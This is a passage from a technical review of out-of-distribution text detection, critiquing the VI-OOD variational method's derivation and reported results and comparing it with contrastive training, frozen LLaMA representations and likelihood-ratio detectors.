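The label term is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, computed from a sampled z. The reconstruction term is high when a second network, the decoder, can recover the text from z. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over z for this text is from a fixed prior distribution p(z). Training maximises the whole expression.

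The gap between the bound and the true log-probability is $D_{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x,y))$. It is zero only if the encoder's distribution over z matches the model's posterior over z given both the text and the label. Training can raise the bound by fitting the data better or by narrowing this gap, so a higher bound does not always mean a better model of the data.

### From the formula to a Transformer

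VI-OOD passes the text through an encoder such as RoBERTa-large and takes the opening marker's vector from every layer, $h^0$ to $h^{L-1}$. A single-layer network turns the last vector into a mean μ, and another turns it into a variance for each dimension. The mean and variances define a Gaussian q(z|x), from which VI-OOD samples one z. The prior p(z) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. A single-layer classifier predicts the label from z.

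The decoder doesn't rebuild the words. Since Zhan and colleagues consider tokens a poor target, the decoder, a single feed-forward block, tries to rebuild a weighted mix of the hidden layers:

$$x^{target} = s_0 h^0 + s_1 h^1 + \dots + s_{L-1} h^{L-1}$$

The weights s are learned along with the rest of the model. A fixed mix would have been hard to choose because the useful layers differed between datasets in preliminary experiments.

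The paper's introduction describes the encoder's distribution as conditioned on a combination of layers, but in the method the combination appears only in the decoder's target. The hidden layers influence detection indirectly, because z comes from the last layer and the objective trains z to contain the information needed to reconstruct the combination. This is the main difference from TRUSTED and the profile methods, which use the hidden layers of every new text.

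At test time the system drops the decoder and the weights, keeps the encoder and the classifier, and can compute any of the usual OOD scores on z. It still samples one z per text, so a text close to the threshold could pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Using the mean μ instead would remove that randomness.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder's two layers produce the vectors $h^0 = (1, 2)$ and $h^1 = (3, 0)$, each with a weight of 0.5. The target is their weighted sum, (2, 1). From $h^1$, the encoder computes a mean of (1, 0.5) and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each dimension. If the random draw is one standard deviation up in the first dimension and one down in the second, z is (1.5, 0). From this z, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and the decoder outputs (1.6, 0.8).

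The label loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with variance 1, a common choice, the reconstruction loss is half the squared error, ignoring a constant. That gives (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10. For Gaussian distributions the KL term has an exact formula,

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right)$$

which gives 0.82 for the first dimension and 0.44 for the second. The total loss is 0.11 + 0.10 + 1.26 = 1.47.

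The KL term dominates here. It would be zero if the encoder output a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every text, but z would then be pure noise. To keep the KL term from overwhelming early training, Zhan and colleagues phase in the reconstruction and KL terms linearly.

### A target that can move

Because the decoder reconstructs a mix of hidden states, the bound applies to the joint probability of that mix and the label, although the derivation is written in terms of the text and the label. If the mix lacks some property of the text, even a perfect reconstruction of the mix will lack it. With RoBERTa-large, the mix is a single vector of 1,024 numbers taken from the opening marker, so it may well omit much of a long review's content.

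A more serious difficulty is that the target depends on the weights and the encoder, which are also being trained. In an image autoencoder, the target is the original picture, which training can't change. Here, the model can reduce the reconstruction loss by making the target easier to reconstruct. If both weights in the worked example fell to zero, the target would be (0, 0) for every text, and a decoder that always output zeros would reconstruct it perfectly. The reconstruction term would then do nothing to make z retain information about the text.

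The usual protection is a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant when computing updates. But the weights s appear only in the target, so a complete stop-gradient would prevent them from being trained. Blocking only the updates to the hidden states would still let the weights shrink to zero. VI-OOD would need a further constraint, for example that the weights sum to 1.

Even that would leave a trivial solution, because a mix that puts all its weight on the lowest layer could be almost constant. The opening marker's vector is identical for every text before the first layer, and one layer may not change it much. There is a hint of this in the thesis's pilot study, where cosine similarity, the first of the four scores to work, started working only at the second layer.

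The paper mentions neither a stop-gradient nor a constraint on s. The README for liam0949's code, *LLM-OOD*, lists the training and scoring commands but doesn't discuss the target. Anyone reproducing the method should check how the training script, `llama_vi.py`, handles it.

The label term offers some protection because the last layer must still separate the classes, so it cannot become constant. Zhan and colleagues also report that the learned weights formed very different patterns for the four ID datasets, so they presumably did not all fall to zero.

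The learning rate may explain why. RoBERTa-large trained for 20 epochs at a rate of 0.00001 on a linear schedule. Assuming batches of 32 texts, the 4,907 training questions in TREC-10 give about 3,100 updates. AdamW changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so if the rate fell steadily to zero, a weight could move by only about 0.015 over the whole run. Unless s had its own learning rate, it was safe from collapse but hardly learned anything, and differences between datasets could reflect random starting values.

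### What the KL term discards

The KL term works against the aim of retaining information. Averaged over texts, it is at least as large as the mutual information between the text and z, so the minimum penalty rises as z keeps more information about the text. Cross-entropy training has no such penalty. VI-OOD adds both this penalty and a reward for keeping information, and what z retains depends on the balance between them.

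The two-feature example from the start shows which features z may ignore. Its second feature had a variance of 0.25 among ID texts and revealed the strange text at (2, 3). Suppose this feature is part of the target and the decoder's variance is 1. If z ignores the feature, the decoder's best output is the feature's mean, and the average reconstruction loss is 0.25/2 = 0.125. Halving the squared error would reduce this loss by 0.06, but for a Gaussian feature it requires at least ½ log 2 = 0.35 of mutual information, so the total loss is lower when z ignores the feature.

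A feature with a variance of 4 is worth keeping, because reducing its squared error from 4 to 1 improves the objective by 1.5 and worsens it by at least 0.69. The objective therefore rewards keeping features that vary widely across ID texts, but not those that vary little. Yet the Mahalanobis score gives the most weight to low-variance directions, and Podolskiy and colleagues saw OOD requests stand out in those directions.

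How much information VI-OOD loses depends on the decoder's variance, the scale of the target and the weight on the KL term. If the hidden states vary enough relative to the decoder's noise, the model will keep nearly every useful feature. The Mahalanobis score improved on VI-OOD's benchmark, so the loss of information evidently did no serious harm there.

The KL term could also help by pulling the distribution of z towards a Gaussian, which may bring the representation closer to the shape that the Mahalanobis score assumes. Part of the improvement would then come from this closer match, whether or not the representation held more information about the text. Training with the label and KL terms but no decoder would test this.

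### Does the failure of likelihood apply?

VI-OOD maximises p(x,y) in training but never uses p(x) as an OOD score, so it avoids the direct form of a problem seen with images, where likelihood had failed badly as a score. After training, it discards the decoder and measures how far a text's z lies from those of the ID texts. An OOD text can have an unusual z even if the model would assign it a high probability.

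The cause of the failure is harder to avoid. Ren and colleagues argued that background features dominate the likelihood, and the same features could dominate the reconstruction loss. Most of the limited information the encoder keeps would then describe a text's length, style and general subject. Those features would help a detector catch film reviews sent to a classifier of news posts, but they would not help it separate requests about unsupported banking services from requests about supported ones, because both have the same background.

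### Three meanings of "unified"

Lee and colleagues, UniNL and VI-OOD all describe their frameworks as unified, but the frameworks unify different things. Lee and colleagues unify the detection of OOD and adversarial inputs, while UniNL unifies the training loss and the score.

Zhan and colleagues use the word "unified" in their title without defining it. Zhan titles the corresponding thesis chapter "A Unified Probabilistic Framework", which suggests that the unifying element is the probability model. The classification loss and the loss meant to help detection both come from one joint distribution, and both train a shared encoder.

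VI-OOD lets developers choose the score to use with its representation, and its loss does not involve cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance. By UniNL's standard, a unified method should remove this mismatch between the training loss and the score. However, UniNL's own experiments gave little sign that matching the two mattered, and VI-OOD's training improved the average AUROC of all four scores it was tested with.

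## How VI-OOD compares with earlier methods (2024)

VI-OOD's training improves the average AUROC and FAR95 of four common OOD scores, and its best result is close to perfect. Zhan and colleagues tested it on Zhou and colleagues' cross-task benchmark, with RoBERTa-large as the encoder. They trained a separate classifier for 20 epochs on each of four ID datasets: SST-2 and IMDB (film reviews), TREC-10 (questions) and 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts). They averaged the results over five random seeds.

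The table compares VI-OOD with cross-entropy training and with a rerun of Zhou and colleagues' contrastive method. Each cell gives AUROC and FAR95, averaged over the four ID datasets.

| Score | Cross-entropy | Contrastive baseline | VI-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.0% / 36.8% | 92.8% / 35.0% | 95.3% / 27.0% |
| Energy | 94.0% / 37.9% | 93.5% / 32.0% | 95.6% / 24.8% |
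| Cosine similarity | 97.9% / 9.7% | 98.9% / 5.2% | 99.3% / 3.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.8% / 6.2% | 99.4% / 2.5% | 99.6% / 1.3% |

Across four datasets and four scores, VI-OOD had a lower FAR95 than cross-entropy in all 16 comparisons and than the contrastive baseline in 13. It also raised the average AUROC of the two output scores, while contrastive training lowered it.

Changing the score still helps more than changing the training. Switching from softmax probability to Mahalanobis distance cuts FAR95 by 31 points without retraining, and training with VI-OOD then cuts it by another 5.

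VI-OOD's gains are less consistent on other measures. On 20 Newsgroups, it lowered the AUROC of softmax probability from 93.9% to 93.3% and that of energy from 95.8% to 94.3%. Zhan and colleagues also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many ID and OOD texts a test contains. For softmax probability on 20 Newsgroups, AUPR fell from 87.4% to 80.1%, which pulled the four-dataset average slightly below that of cross-entropy (89.8% against 90.5%). The paper's statement that VI-OOD beats every baseline on average across various metrics is therefore not quite right.

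### An average that does not match its rows

The paper's main claim is that VI-OOD cuts FAR95 by 78.9%, from 6.21% to 1.31%, compared with its best baseline, cross-entropy with the Mahalanobis score. But the contrastive baseline with the same score did better, by more than the paper's summary suggests.

The printed average FAR95 for that combination is 3.93%. The four results behind it are 2.98%, 0.05%, 0.97% and 5.89%, which average 2.47%. The AUROC and AUPR averages for the same combination are wrong too, at 99.17% and 97.43% where the rows give about 99.4% and 98.6%. All three slips make the baseline look worse. The other nine averages for contrastive training are correct, so a likely explanation is that someone updated a row and not the summary. It is also possible that a row is wrong and the summary is right. (The table above uses the recomputed values.)

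Zhan's 2023 thesis has the same cross-entropy and VI-OOD results but no contrastive baseline, so those rows must have been added later. The thesis also shows a smaller error in the main table, which gives cosine similarity an AUPR of 88.71% on 20 Newsgroups, the same as energy, although the detailed results average 94.81%. VI-OOD's gain over cosine similarity on that dataset is therefore about 2.4 points, not the printed 8.5.

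VI-OOD's 1.31% is 47% lower than the recomputed 2.47%. All of that reduction comes from one dataset. A reduction of this size would still be a clear win if it held across datasets.

### The margin loss, dataset by dataset

The next table gives FAR95 with the Mahalanobis score, comparing the results of Zhan and colleagues with those Zhou and colleagues had published for their own method.

| ID data | Cross-entropy, Zhou and colleagues | Cross-entropy, Zhan and colleagues | Margin loss, Zhou and colleagues | Contrastive baseline, Zhan and colleagues | VI-OOD |
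| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 18.3% | 11.50% | 0.6% | 2.98% | 3.62% |
| IMDB | 0.7% | 0.70% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| TREC-10 | 2.7% | 4.87% | 0.4% | 0.97% | 0.79% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.3% | 7.77% | 6.0% | 5.89% | 0.61% |
| Average | 7.3% | 6.21% | 1.7% | 2.47% | 1.31% |
| Average without 20 Newsgroups | 7.2% | 5.69% | 0.3% | 1.33% | 1.54% |

On 20 Newsgroups, VI-OOD accepted about a tenth as many OOD texts as either version of contrastive training. On the other three datasets, contrastive training was slightly ahead on average in the rerun and further ahead in the original results. The VI-OOD results have no standard deviations, so a gap like 2.98% against 3.62% could be due to chance.

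Zhan and colleagues do not say which of the two contrastive losses they reran, but it was almost certainly the margin loss. Their baseline sharply lowered FAR95 on SST-2, whereas the supervised contrastive loss had raised it from 18.3% to 26.6% in the original experiments.

The split is even clearer across the 26 individual dataset pairs, for which Zhan's thesis lists VI-OOD's results. The margin loss as originally published had a lower FAR95 than VI-OOD on 15 pairs, sometimes by a tenth of a point or less, and the two methods tied on four. VI-OOD had the lower FAR95 on the other seven, which are the seven pairs that use 20 Newsgroups as ID data.

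The number of classes may explain why this happened on that dataset, which has 20 while the others have two or six. The margin loss compares texts within a batch, and Zhou and colleagues used batches of 32. If the 20 classes are equally common, about one post in five has no other post of its own class in the batch, so the loss has nothing to pull it towards. With six classes that almost never happens. VI-OOD's reconstruction term works on each text separately and doesn't have this problem. Nobody has tested this explanation, but rerunning the margin loss with larger batches would test it.

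### Do the two papers use the same test?

The experimental setup in the thesis mostly matches the one in the 2024 paper. Both use the same eight datasets, with the same numbers of training and validation texts for SST-2, TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups. According to the 2024 paper, each ID dataset serves as OOD data for the others, which would include pairing SST-2 with IMDB. But the thesis leaves that pair out, as Zhou and colleagues did, and its detailed results reproduce the paper's averages.

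The experimental setups differ slightly. The thesis lists 545 test questions for TREC-10, while the earlier paper lists 500. Zhou and colleagues trained for 10 epochs instead of 20. They also divided 20 Newsgroups at random, so the two teams may have trained on different posts.

Both groups trained classifiers with the same cross-entropy loss, so the differences between their results give a rough idea of how much such details matter. On SST-2, the results differ by almost 7 points, which is more than VI-OOD's average gain over cross-entropy. Results for individual dataset pairs differ even more, and not in a consistent direction. When an SST-2 classifier was tested on posts from 20 Newsgroups, FAR95 was 39.5% in the earlier paper and 23.7% in the later one. For TREC-10 questions, it was 13.2% and 26.2%, respectively.

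The 0.6% and 3.62% figures are therefore not enough to conclude that the margin loss is six times better on SST-2. The 20 Newsgroups result is much more reliable, because the two groups' results agree to within half a point on cross-entropy and about a tenth of a point on contrastive training. VI-OOD is more than 5 points better than both.

### What VI-OOD recovers on 20 Newsgroups

Frozen encoders had already come close to 0% on this dataset. The table gives FAR95 with the Mahalanobis score for each source of OOD texts. The cross-entropy and VI-OOD columns come from Zhan's thesis, and the margin-loss column comes from Zhou and colleagues. The last column comes from Uppaal and colleagues, who used a frozen RoBERTa-base and did not test TREC-10 or WMT16.

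| OOD texts | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | VI-OOD | Frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| TREC-10 | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0% | – |
| Multi30K | 5.4% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |
| WMT16 | 13.1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | – |
| MNLI | 8.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| RTE | 17.2% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0% |
| IMDB | 3.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

VI-OOD's errors look like the frozen encoder's. Both do worst on IMDB, which was one of the easier sources for the cross-entropy classifier. VI-OOD cut FAR95 from an average of 8.5% to 0.3% on the other six sources, but only from 3.4% to 2.6% on IMDB.

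As with the frozen encoder, text length could explain this pattern, because IMDB reviews are the only OOD texts about as long as the posts. The joint objective should encourage the model to retain information about length, but the gain is less impressive if that is its source. Long posts and long reviews may have other things in common, so the pattern doesn't prove that length is responsible.

The SST-2 results only partly support the length explanation. Two OOD sources account for about 90% of VI-OOD's improvement over cross-entropy there. On 20 Newsgroups, which Zhan and colleagues paired with SST-2 in their pilot study of hidden layers, FAR95 fell from 23.7% to 0.1%. On TREC-10, it fell from 26.2% to 6.6%. TREC-10 questions are as short as many film-review sentences, so VI-OOD must have kept information other than length, perhaps that they are questions. On the remaining four sources,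 average FAR95 fell only from 4.8% to 3.8%.

However, the frozen encoder can't classify posts by itself, and with a trained output layer it reached only 61% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for VI-OOD's classifier. A single network that classifies this well and detects out-of-distribution text almost as well as the frozen encoder is an achievement, at least for posts like these.

A developer could also get both by running a frozen encoder beside a fine-tuned one, as GNOME does. It is unknown whether that would beat VI-OOD, and frozen features don't always work well. With SST-2 as ID data, Chen and colleagues' frozen RoBERTa-base missed 35.8% of OOD texts, while VI-OOD missed 3.6% on a similar set of OOD sources.

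### The cost in classification accuracy

VI-OOD's classifiers were slightly less accurate on three of the four datasets.

| ID data | Cross-entropy | VI-OOD | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 96.21% | 96.38% | +0.17 |
| IMDB | 95.33% | 94.54% | −0.79 |
| TREC-10 | 97.8% | 97.0% | −0.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.99% | 93.35% | −0.64 |

Zhan and colleagues consider these gaps small enough to ignore in practice. That is fair for TREC-10, where 0.8 points is about four questions. On IMDB the gap is roughly 200 of 25,000 reviews, which is too many to explain by the choice of test reviews, although variation between training runs could explain some of it. The margin loss seems to reduce accuracy less, changing it by between −0.2 and +0.3 points in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

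The loss of accuracy matters because ID texts usually far outnumber OOD texts. Suppose 10,000 posts reach the 20 Newsgroups classifier and 500 of them are OOD. With the Mahalanobis score, cross-entropy training would let through about 39 of the OOD posts and VI-OOD about 3, a difference of 36 mistakes. But VI-OOD's lower accuracy would lead it to misclassify about 61 more of the 9,500 ID posts, though the detector may reject some of those. If all mistakes are equally bad, VI-OOD is better only when more than about 8% of posts are OOD.

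For IMDB, the same calculation puts the break-even point above 60% because cross-entropy already missed only 0.7% of OOD texts, so a developer working with IMDB has little reason to switch. For SST-2, switching involves no trade-off because both accuracy and detection improved over cross-entropy.

### LLaMA-2

Zhan and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on two of the four ID datasets. They gave it an output layer for classification and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each cell shows AUROC and FAR95.

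| Score | SST-2, cross-entropy | SST-2, VI-OOD | TREC-10, cross-entropy | TREC-10, VI-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.2% / 70.4% | 83.1% / 65.3% | 99.3% / 0.64% | 98.7% / 5.69% |
| Energy | 70.1% / 67.8% | 80.2% / 66.9% | 99.9% / 0.14% | 98.6% / 7.40% |
| Cosine similarity | 89.2% / 26.5% | 96.0% / 7.2% | 98.2% / 11.1% | 100% / 0% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.1% / 84.4% | 95.4% / 12.5% | 84.4% / 71.9% | 99.96% / 0.12% |

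The largest change was on SST-2, where the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 46.1% to 95.4%. However, 46.1% is worse than guessing, and cosine similarity reached 89.2% on the same classifier. The cross-entropy representation therefore held a good deal of information about which texts were OOD that the Mahalanobis score did not capture.

One possible cause is a poorly estimated covariance matrix. LLaMA-2-7B represents a text with 4,096 numbers, four times as many as RoBERTa-large. TREC-10 has 4,907 training questions, barely enough to estimate an invertible matrix of that size, and its 545 validation questions would be far too few. The paper doesn't specify which texts the score was fitted on, or how many numbers VI-OOD's own representation has. If it has fewer than 4,096, some of the improvement may come from its smaller size. A copying error is also possible, because 84.41% appears twice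 in the cross-entropy row for this score, as the FAR95 on SST-2 and as the AUROC on TREC-10.

A fairer comparison uses the best score for each kind of training. FAR95 then falls from 26.5% to 7.2% on SST-2, still a large gain, but only from 0.14% to 0% on TREC-10. LLaMA-2 also remained behind the much smaller RoBERTa-large on SST-2, with which VI-OOD had reached a FAR95 of 3.6%.

VI-OOD made detection on TREC-10 worse with the two output scores. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a richer representation helps the distance scores but makes the logits more ambiguous. If this were a general effect, output scores would usually get worse, but their FAR95 did so in only one of the six pairs of classifiers the researchers trained (four with RoBERTa and two with LLaMA-2). An output layer can also give unhelpful features a weight of zero, so extra information in the representation need not affect the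 logits.

VI-OOD's random sampling at test time may be a better explanation, because the noise passes directly into the logits. For TREC-10, the FAR95 threshold depends on only the 25 or so lowest-scoring questions. If noise lowers the scores of a few dozen questions, the threshold drops for all texts, and more OOD texts pass as in-distribution. Cross-entropy made almost no errors on this dataset, so extra noise could only make the results worse. Scoring the same classifier with the mean of z instead of a sample would show whether this explanation is right, and would take little computation.

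### Missing comparisons

All of these results come from cross-task tests. Zhan and colleagues held out no classes, so there is no evidence that VI-OOD helps when the unfamiliar text belongs to a new class from a familiar source. The margin loss had already done badly on such a test, accepting 73% of 20 Newsgroups posts on a held-out subject. If VI-OOD's gain on 20 Newsgroups comes from length and similar features, it should mostly disappear in this harder test, because posts on a held-out subject are as long as the others.

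VI-OOD's published results don't cover dialogue requests either, although Zhan's thesis uses them in its chapter on pseudo-outliers. The results are therefore of very little use to a bank that wants to catch requests for services it doesn't offer.

The third gap is a change of source with the same labels. The method might do well here, since a representation that retains information about length and style should easily distinguish SST-2 from IMDB.

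The comparison also lacks several obvious baselines. Zhan and colleagues cite work on frozen encoders and LaCL but don't test VI-OOD against either. Given their pilot study, the simplest baseline would be the Mahalanobis score at a middle layer of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, which needs no new training objective. But the main results compare VI-OOD only with scores from the last layer.

The source of the improvement is also uncertain because there is no ablation of the loss terms. The results on 20 Newsgroups make it plausible that reconstructing the hidden layers helps, but the improvement could also come from the KL term or from the noise in z, which may act as a regulariser.

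### Later work

No later paper appears to have rerun VI-OOD by December 2026, so all the evidence for it comes from its authors. liam0949's code release lists only one training script for the method, and the script's name refers to LLaMA. Anyone repeating the main experiments, which use RoBERTa, would need to check whether the script supports them.

In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues compared their detector with distance scores, a one-class network and two measures of the model's uncertainty, but not with VI-OOD. The omission is reasonable because they work on summarisation and translation, which have no classes, and VI-OOD's objective includes a label. One could drop the label term and train on reconstruction alone, but nobody seems to have tried this.

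Their results do bear on VI-OOD's design. They illustrate the problem with a toy example in which every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them. They also tested real text by giving CNN articles to a system trained to summarise BBC articles. With the same summarising model, the Mahalanobis score on averaged token vectors had a FAR95 of 92.2%, and their learned weighting of the tokens had 12.9%. VI-OOD reconstructs only the opening marker's vectors, so it cannot use information that is in a text's other tokens but not in the marker.

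The lack of a frozen baseline also matters more now. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that detection from frozen features improves as the pre-trained model gets better, for both language and images. The performance gap between their two kinds of detector, one based on local neighbourhoods and the other on the overall distribution, also disappeared with scale. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, by contrast, two distance scores on the same fine-tuned classifier differed by 43 AUROC points. Computing both scores on LLaMA-2 before fine-tuning would show how much of the problem that VI-OOD corrects was already present.

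## Large language models as the source of representations (2023 to 2026)

LLaMA-2 was an almost perfect detector of text from other tasks before Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned it. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested the frozen 7-billion-parameter model with SST-2's film reviews as ID data. It reached an AUROC of 99.1% with the Mahalanobis score and 99.7% with cosine similarity. In the VI-OOD paper, ordinary fine-tuning lowered these figures to 46.1% and 89.2%, while VI-OOD training gave about 95% and 96%. VI-OOD therefore recovered most of the loss from fine-tuning but did not improve on the original model. All three VI-OOD authors also worked on the 2023 study, so it is more surprising that their later paper omits the frozen baseline.

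### One vector from a generative model

LLaMA and most other large language models generate text one token at a time, and each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A marker at the front, like BERT's CLS, would therefore have the same vector for every text. Likewise, "block" has the same vector in "block my card" and "block my number". Only the last token can attend to the whole text, so Liu and colleagues used its vector as the representation. Other studies average all the token vectors, sometimes giving later tokens more weight.

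A generative model also has no output layer for the developer's classes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to write the name of the right class after the text. If the name consists of tokens $a_1$ to $a_L$, training maximises

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

For the softmax and energy scores, they used only the first token of each class name and renamed classes that shared a first token.

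Systems that summarise or translate text have no classes. Lang and colleagues point out that OOD inputs may do more harm in these systems than in ordinary classification, because the model predicts one token at a time and each prediction depends on the earlier ones.

### Frozen LLaMA and unfamiliar requests

Liu and colleagues tested the original LLaMA at four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In cross-task tests with SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as ID data, every size accepted less than 1% of OOD texts with either distance score. Text length can't explain the SST-2 result, because several of the OOD datasets also contain short texts. A frozen RoBERTa-large had a FAR95 of 15.2% on the same test with the Mahalanobis score.

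Held-out classes were harder to detect in a test that used the banking and travel requests in CLINC150, with half the intents in each area held out. The table gives AUROC and FAR95 with cosine similarity.

| Model | Banking | Travel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B, frozen | 89.1% / 58.7% | 88.7% / 73.8% |
| LLaMA-13B, frozen | 90.3% / 51.4% | 92.2% / 73.0% |
| LLaMA-30B, frozen | 91.0% / 42.4% | 92.8% / 52.3% |
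| LLaMA-65B, frozen | 95.6% / 20.0% | 97.6% / 7.6% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 96.4% / 14.7% | 97.8% / 4.9% |

Fine-tuning the smallest model on the intent labels improved detection slightly more than making it nine times larger. This is the study's most useful result for a bank because it concerns requests for unsupported banking services. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached an AUROC of only 82.1% on the banking requests, using the Mahalanobis score. It classified most questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month", as questions about bank balances, while LLaMA usually rejected them.

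Fine-tuning LLaMA did not cause the trade-off seen with RoBERTa between detecting new classes and detecting new sources. The fully fine-tuned LLaMA-7B classified 97.6% of SST-2 sentences correctly and accepted only 0.4% of OOD texts with the Mahalanobis score. The form of training seems to matter, because when the researchers added an ordinary output layer instead, the model overfitted more and every score detected OOD texts less well. They made that comparison only on SST-2, but LLaMA-2 also had this kind of output layer when it did poorly in the VI-OOD paper.

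The frozen model's output scores were much weaker than its distance scores. On SST-2, LLaMA-7B's energy score had an AUROC of 36.8%, because a model that has not been trained to answer with a class name gives those names fairly arbitrary logits. Compressing the frozen model's weights to 8-bit integers lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 99.1% to 95.5%.

### How far the geometry explains it

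Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's success to how its representations spread out. They measure this with the average cosine similarity between pairs of different texts:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\Big|\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j)\Big|$$

An average cosine similarity near 1 means all the vectors point almost the same way. On CLINC150, the average was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large, an angle of about 2.4° between typical vectors, and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B, an angle of about 62°. The paper calls LLaMA's representations isotropic, meaning they have no preferred direction. That is too strong, since isotropic vectors would average close to zero, but LLaMA's representations are much closer to isotropic than RoBERTa's.

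A large component shared by every vector is a good explanation for poor results with cosine similarity, because it makes the angles between texts tiny. The Mahalanobis score subtracts the class mean first, which removes any shared component. On SST-2, frozen RoBERTa-large did much worse with cosine similarity (AUROC 91.9%) than with the Mahalanobis score (97.1%), while the two scores did equally well with LLaMA-7B.

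The narrow cone doesn't explain the fine-tuned RoBERTa's errors, although the paper uses it to explain them too. Fine-tuning breaks up the cone, and Podolskiy and colleagues had found that the class means of a fine-tuned RoBERTa were almost at right angles to each other on the same dataset. LLaMA must handle bills and balances better for some other reason, such as its size or pre-training.

On frozen models, the Mahalanobis score had the higher AUROC in ten of the 16 comparisons and cosine similarity in five, although the abstract suggests that cosine similarity is clearly better. Cosine similarity does have an advantage with very little data. With one example per class, it reached 90.5% on the banking requests, while the Mahalanobis score reached exactly 50%. Each class mean is then the class's only example, so the measured covariance is zero and the Mahalanobis score cannot use it to scale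 distances.

### A model compared with its own past

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually still have the original. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}, \qquad \log S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\theta'}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

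Here θ is the pre-trained model, and θ′ is the same model after training on ID texts without labels. A higher score means the text is more OOD. In theory, the best score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. The OOD density is unknown, so the score uses the pre-trained model's density over general language as a substitute.

For example, the fine-tuning texts might be legal documents. Words common to most writing cancel out, so if "the" has a probability of 0.3 under both models, it adds nothing to log S. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "plaintiff" from 0.001 to 0.02, that word adds −3.0, and if it lowered the probability of "chicken" from 0.001 to 0.0002, that word adds 1.6.

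Earlier likelihood ratios used a background model trained on corrupted ID texts, which also removed the ID source's style from the ratio. The pre-trained model never specialised in that style, so the style should remain in the ratio and help reveal a change of source. The table compares the AUROC of Llama-2-7B with that of smaller classifiers fine-tuned on class labels and scored with Mahalanobis distance.

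| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio | Classifier trained on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.8% | 100% | 98.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 6.3% | 100% | 94.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 75.5% | 100% | 96.1% |
| ROSTD | Unknown requests | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | Two held-out intents | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | Unknown requests | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

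The ratio completely reversed the failures in the first two rows, where plain likelihood again favoured short texts. Length may still have helped the ratio a little. Every token that suits the ID source lowers log S, so long newsgroup posts can score far lower than any short sentence. But the ratio also separated the posts from IMDB reviews, which are about as long.

On CLINC150, labels helped more than a larger model did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dataset's 150 classes give a labelled method much more to learn from than SNIPS or ROSTD do. Model size also made little difference, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 91.5%, while Wu and colleagues had reported 91.7% using plain likelihood from GPT-2 small trained from scratch. The ratio may therefore help here mainly by correcting for a pre-trained model's general knowledge.

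The ratio can worsen detection on text that isn't ordinary language. With no spam in the training data, it raised Llama-2-7B's AUROC from 72.1% to 99.1% on spam in the Enron email collection but lowered it from 96.0% to 86.6% on spam text messages. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, and both models assign the misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels the signal that identifies the spam. Replacing the pre-trained model with one fine-tuned on spam brought the AUROC to 100%, but this requires examples of spam.

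The ratio also works poorly on short questions. For a Llama-2 model specialised in law, the ratio on the question alone had an AUROC of 24.6% for detecting general-knowledge questions from SQuAD. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model answer first and computed the ratio on the answer, which raised the AUROC to 90.8%. Specialised models tend to answer unfamiliar questions strangely. For example, when a model trained on mathematics was asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated what percentage of states have them. Using the answer was much less reliable for that model, with an AUROC of 63.8% for distinguishing SQuAD questions from competition mathematics.

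### Pooling tokens without averaging them away

A toy example by Hofmann and colleagues showed that averaging token vectors can hide what is unusual about a text. Their method, AP-OOD (February 2026), replaces the average with attention pooling. The language model stays frozen, and the detector learns M vectors $w_1$ to $w_M$, called heads, each of which defines a weighted average of the token vectors.

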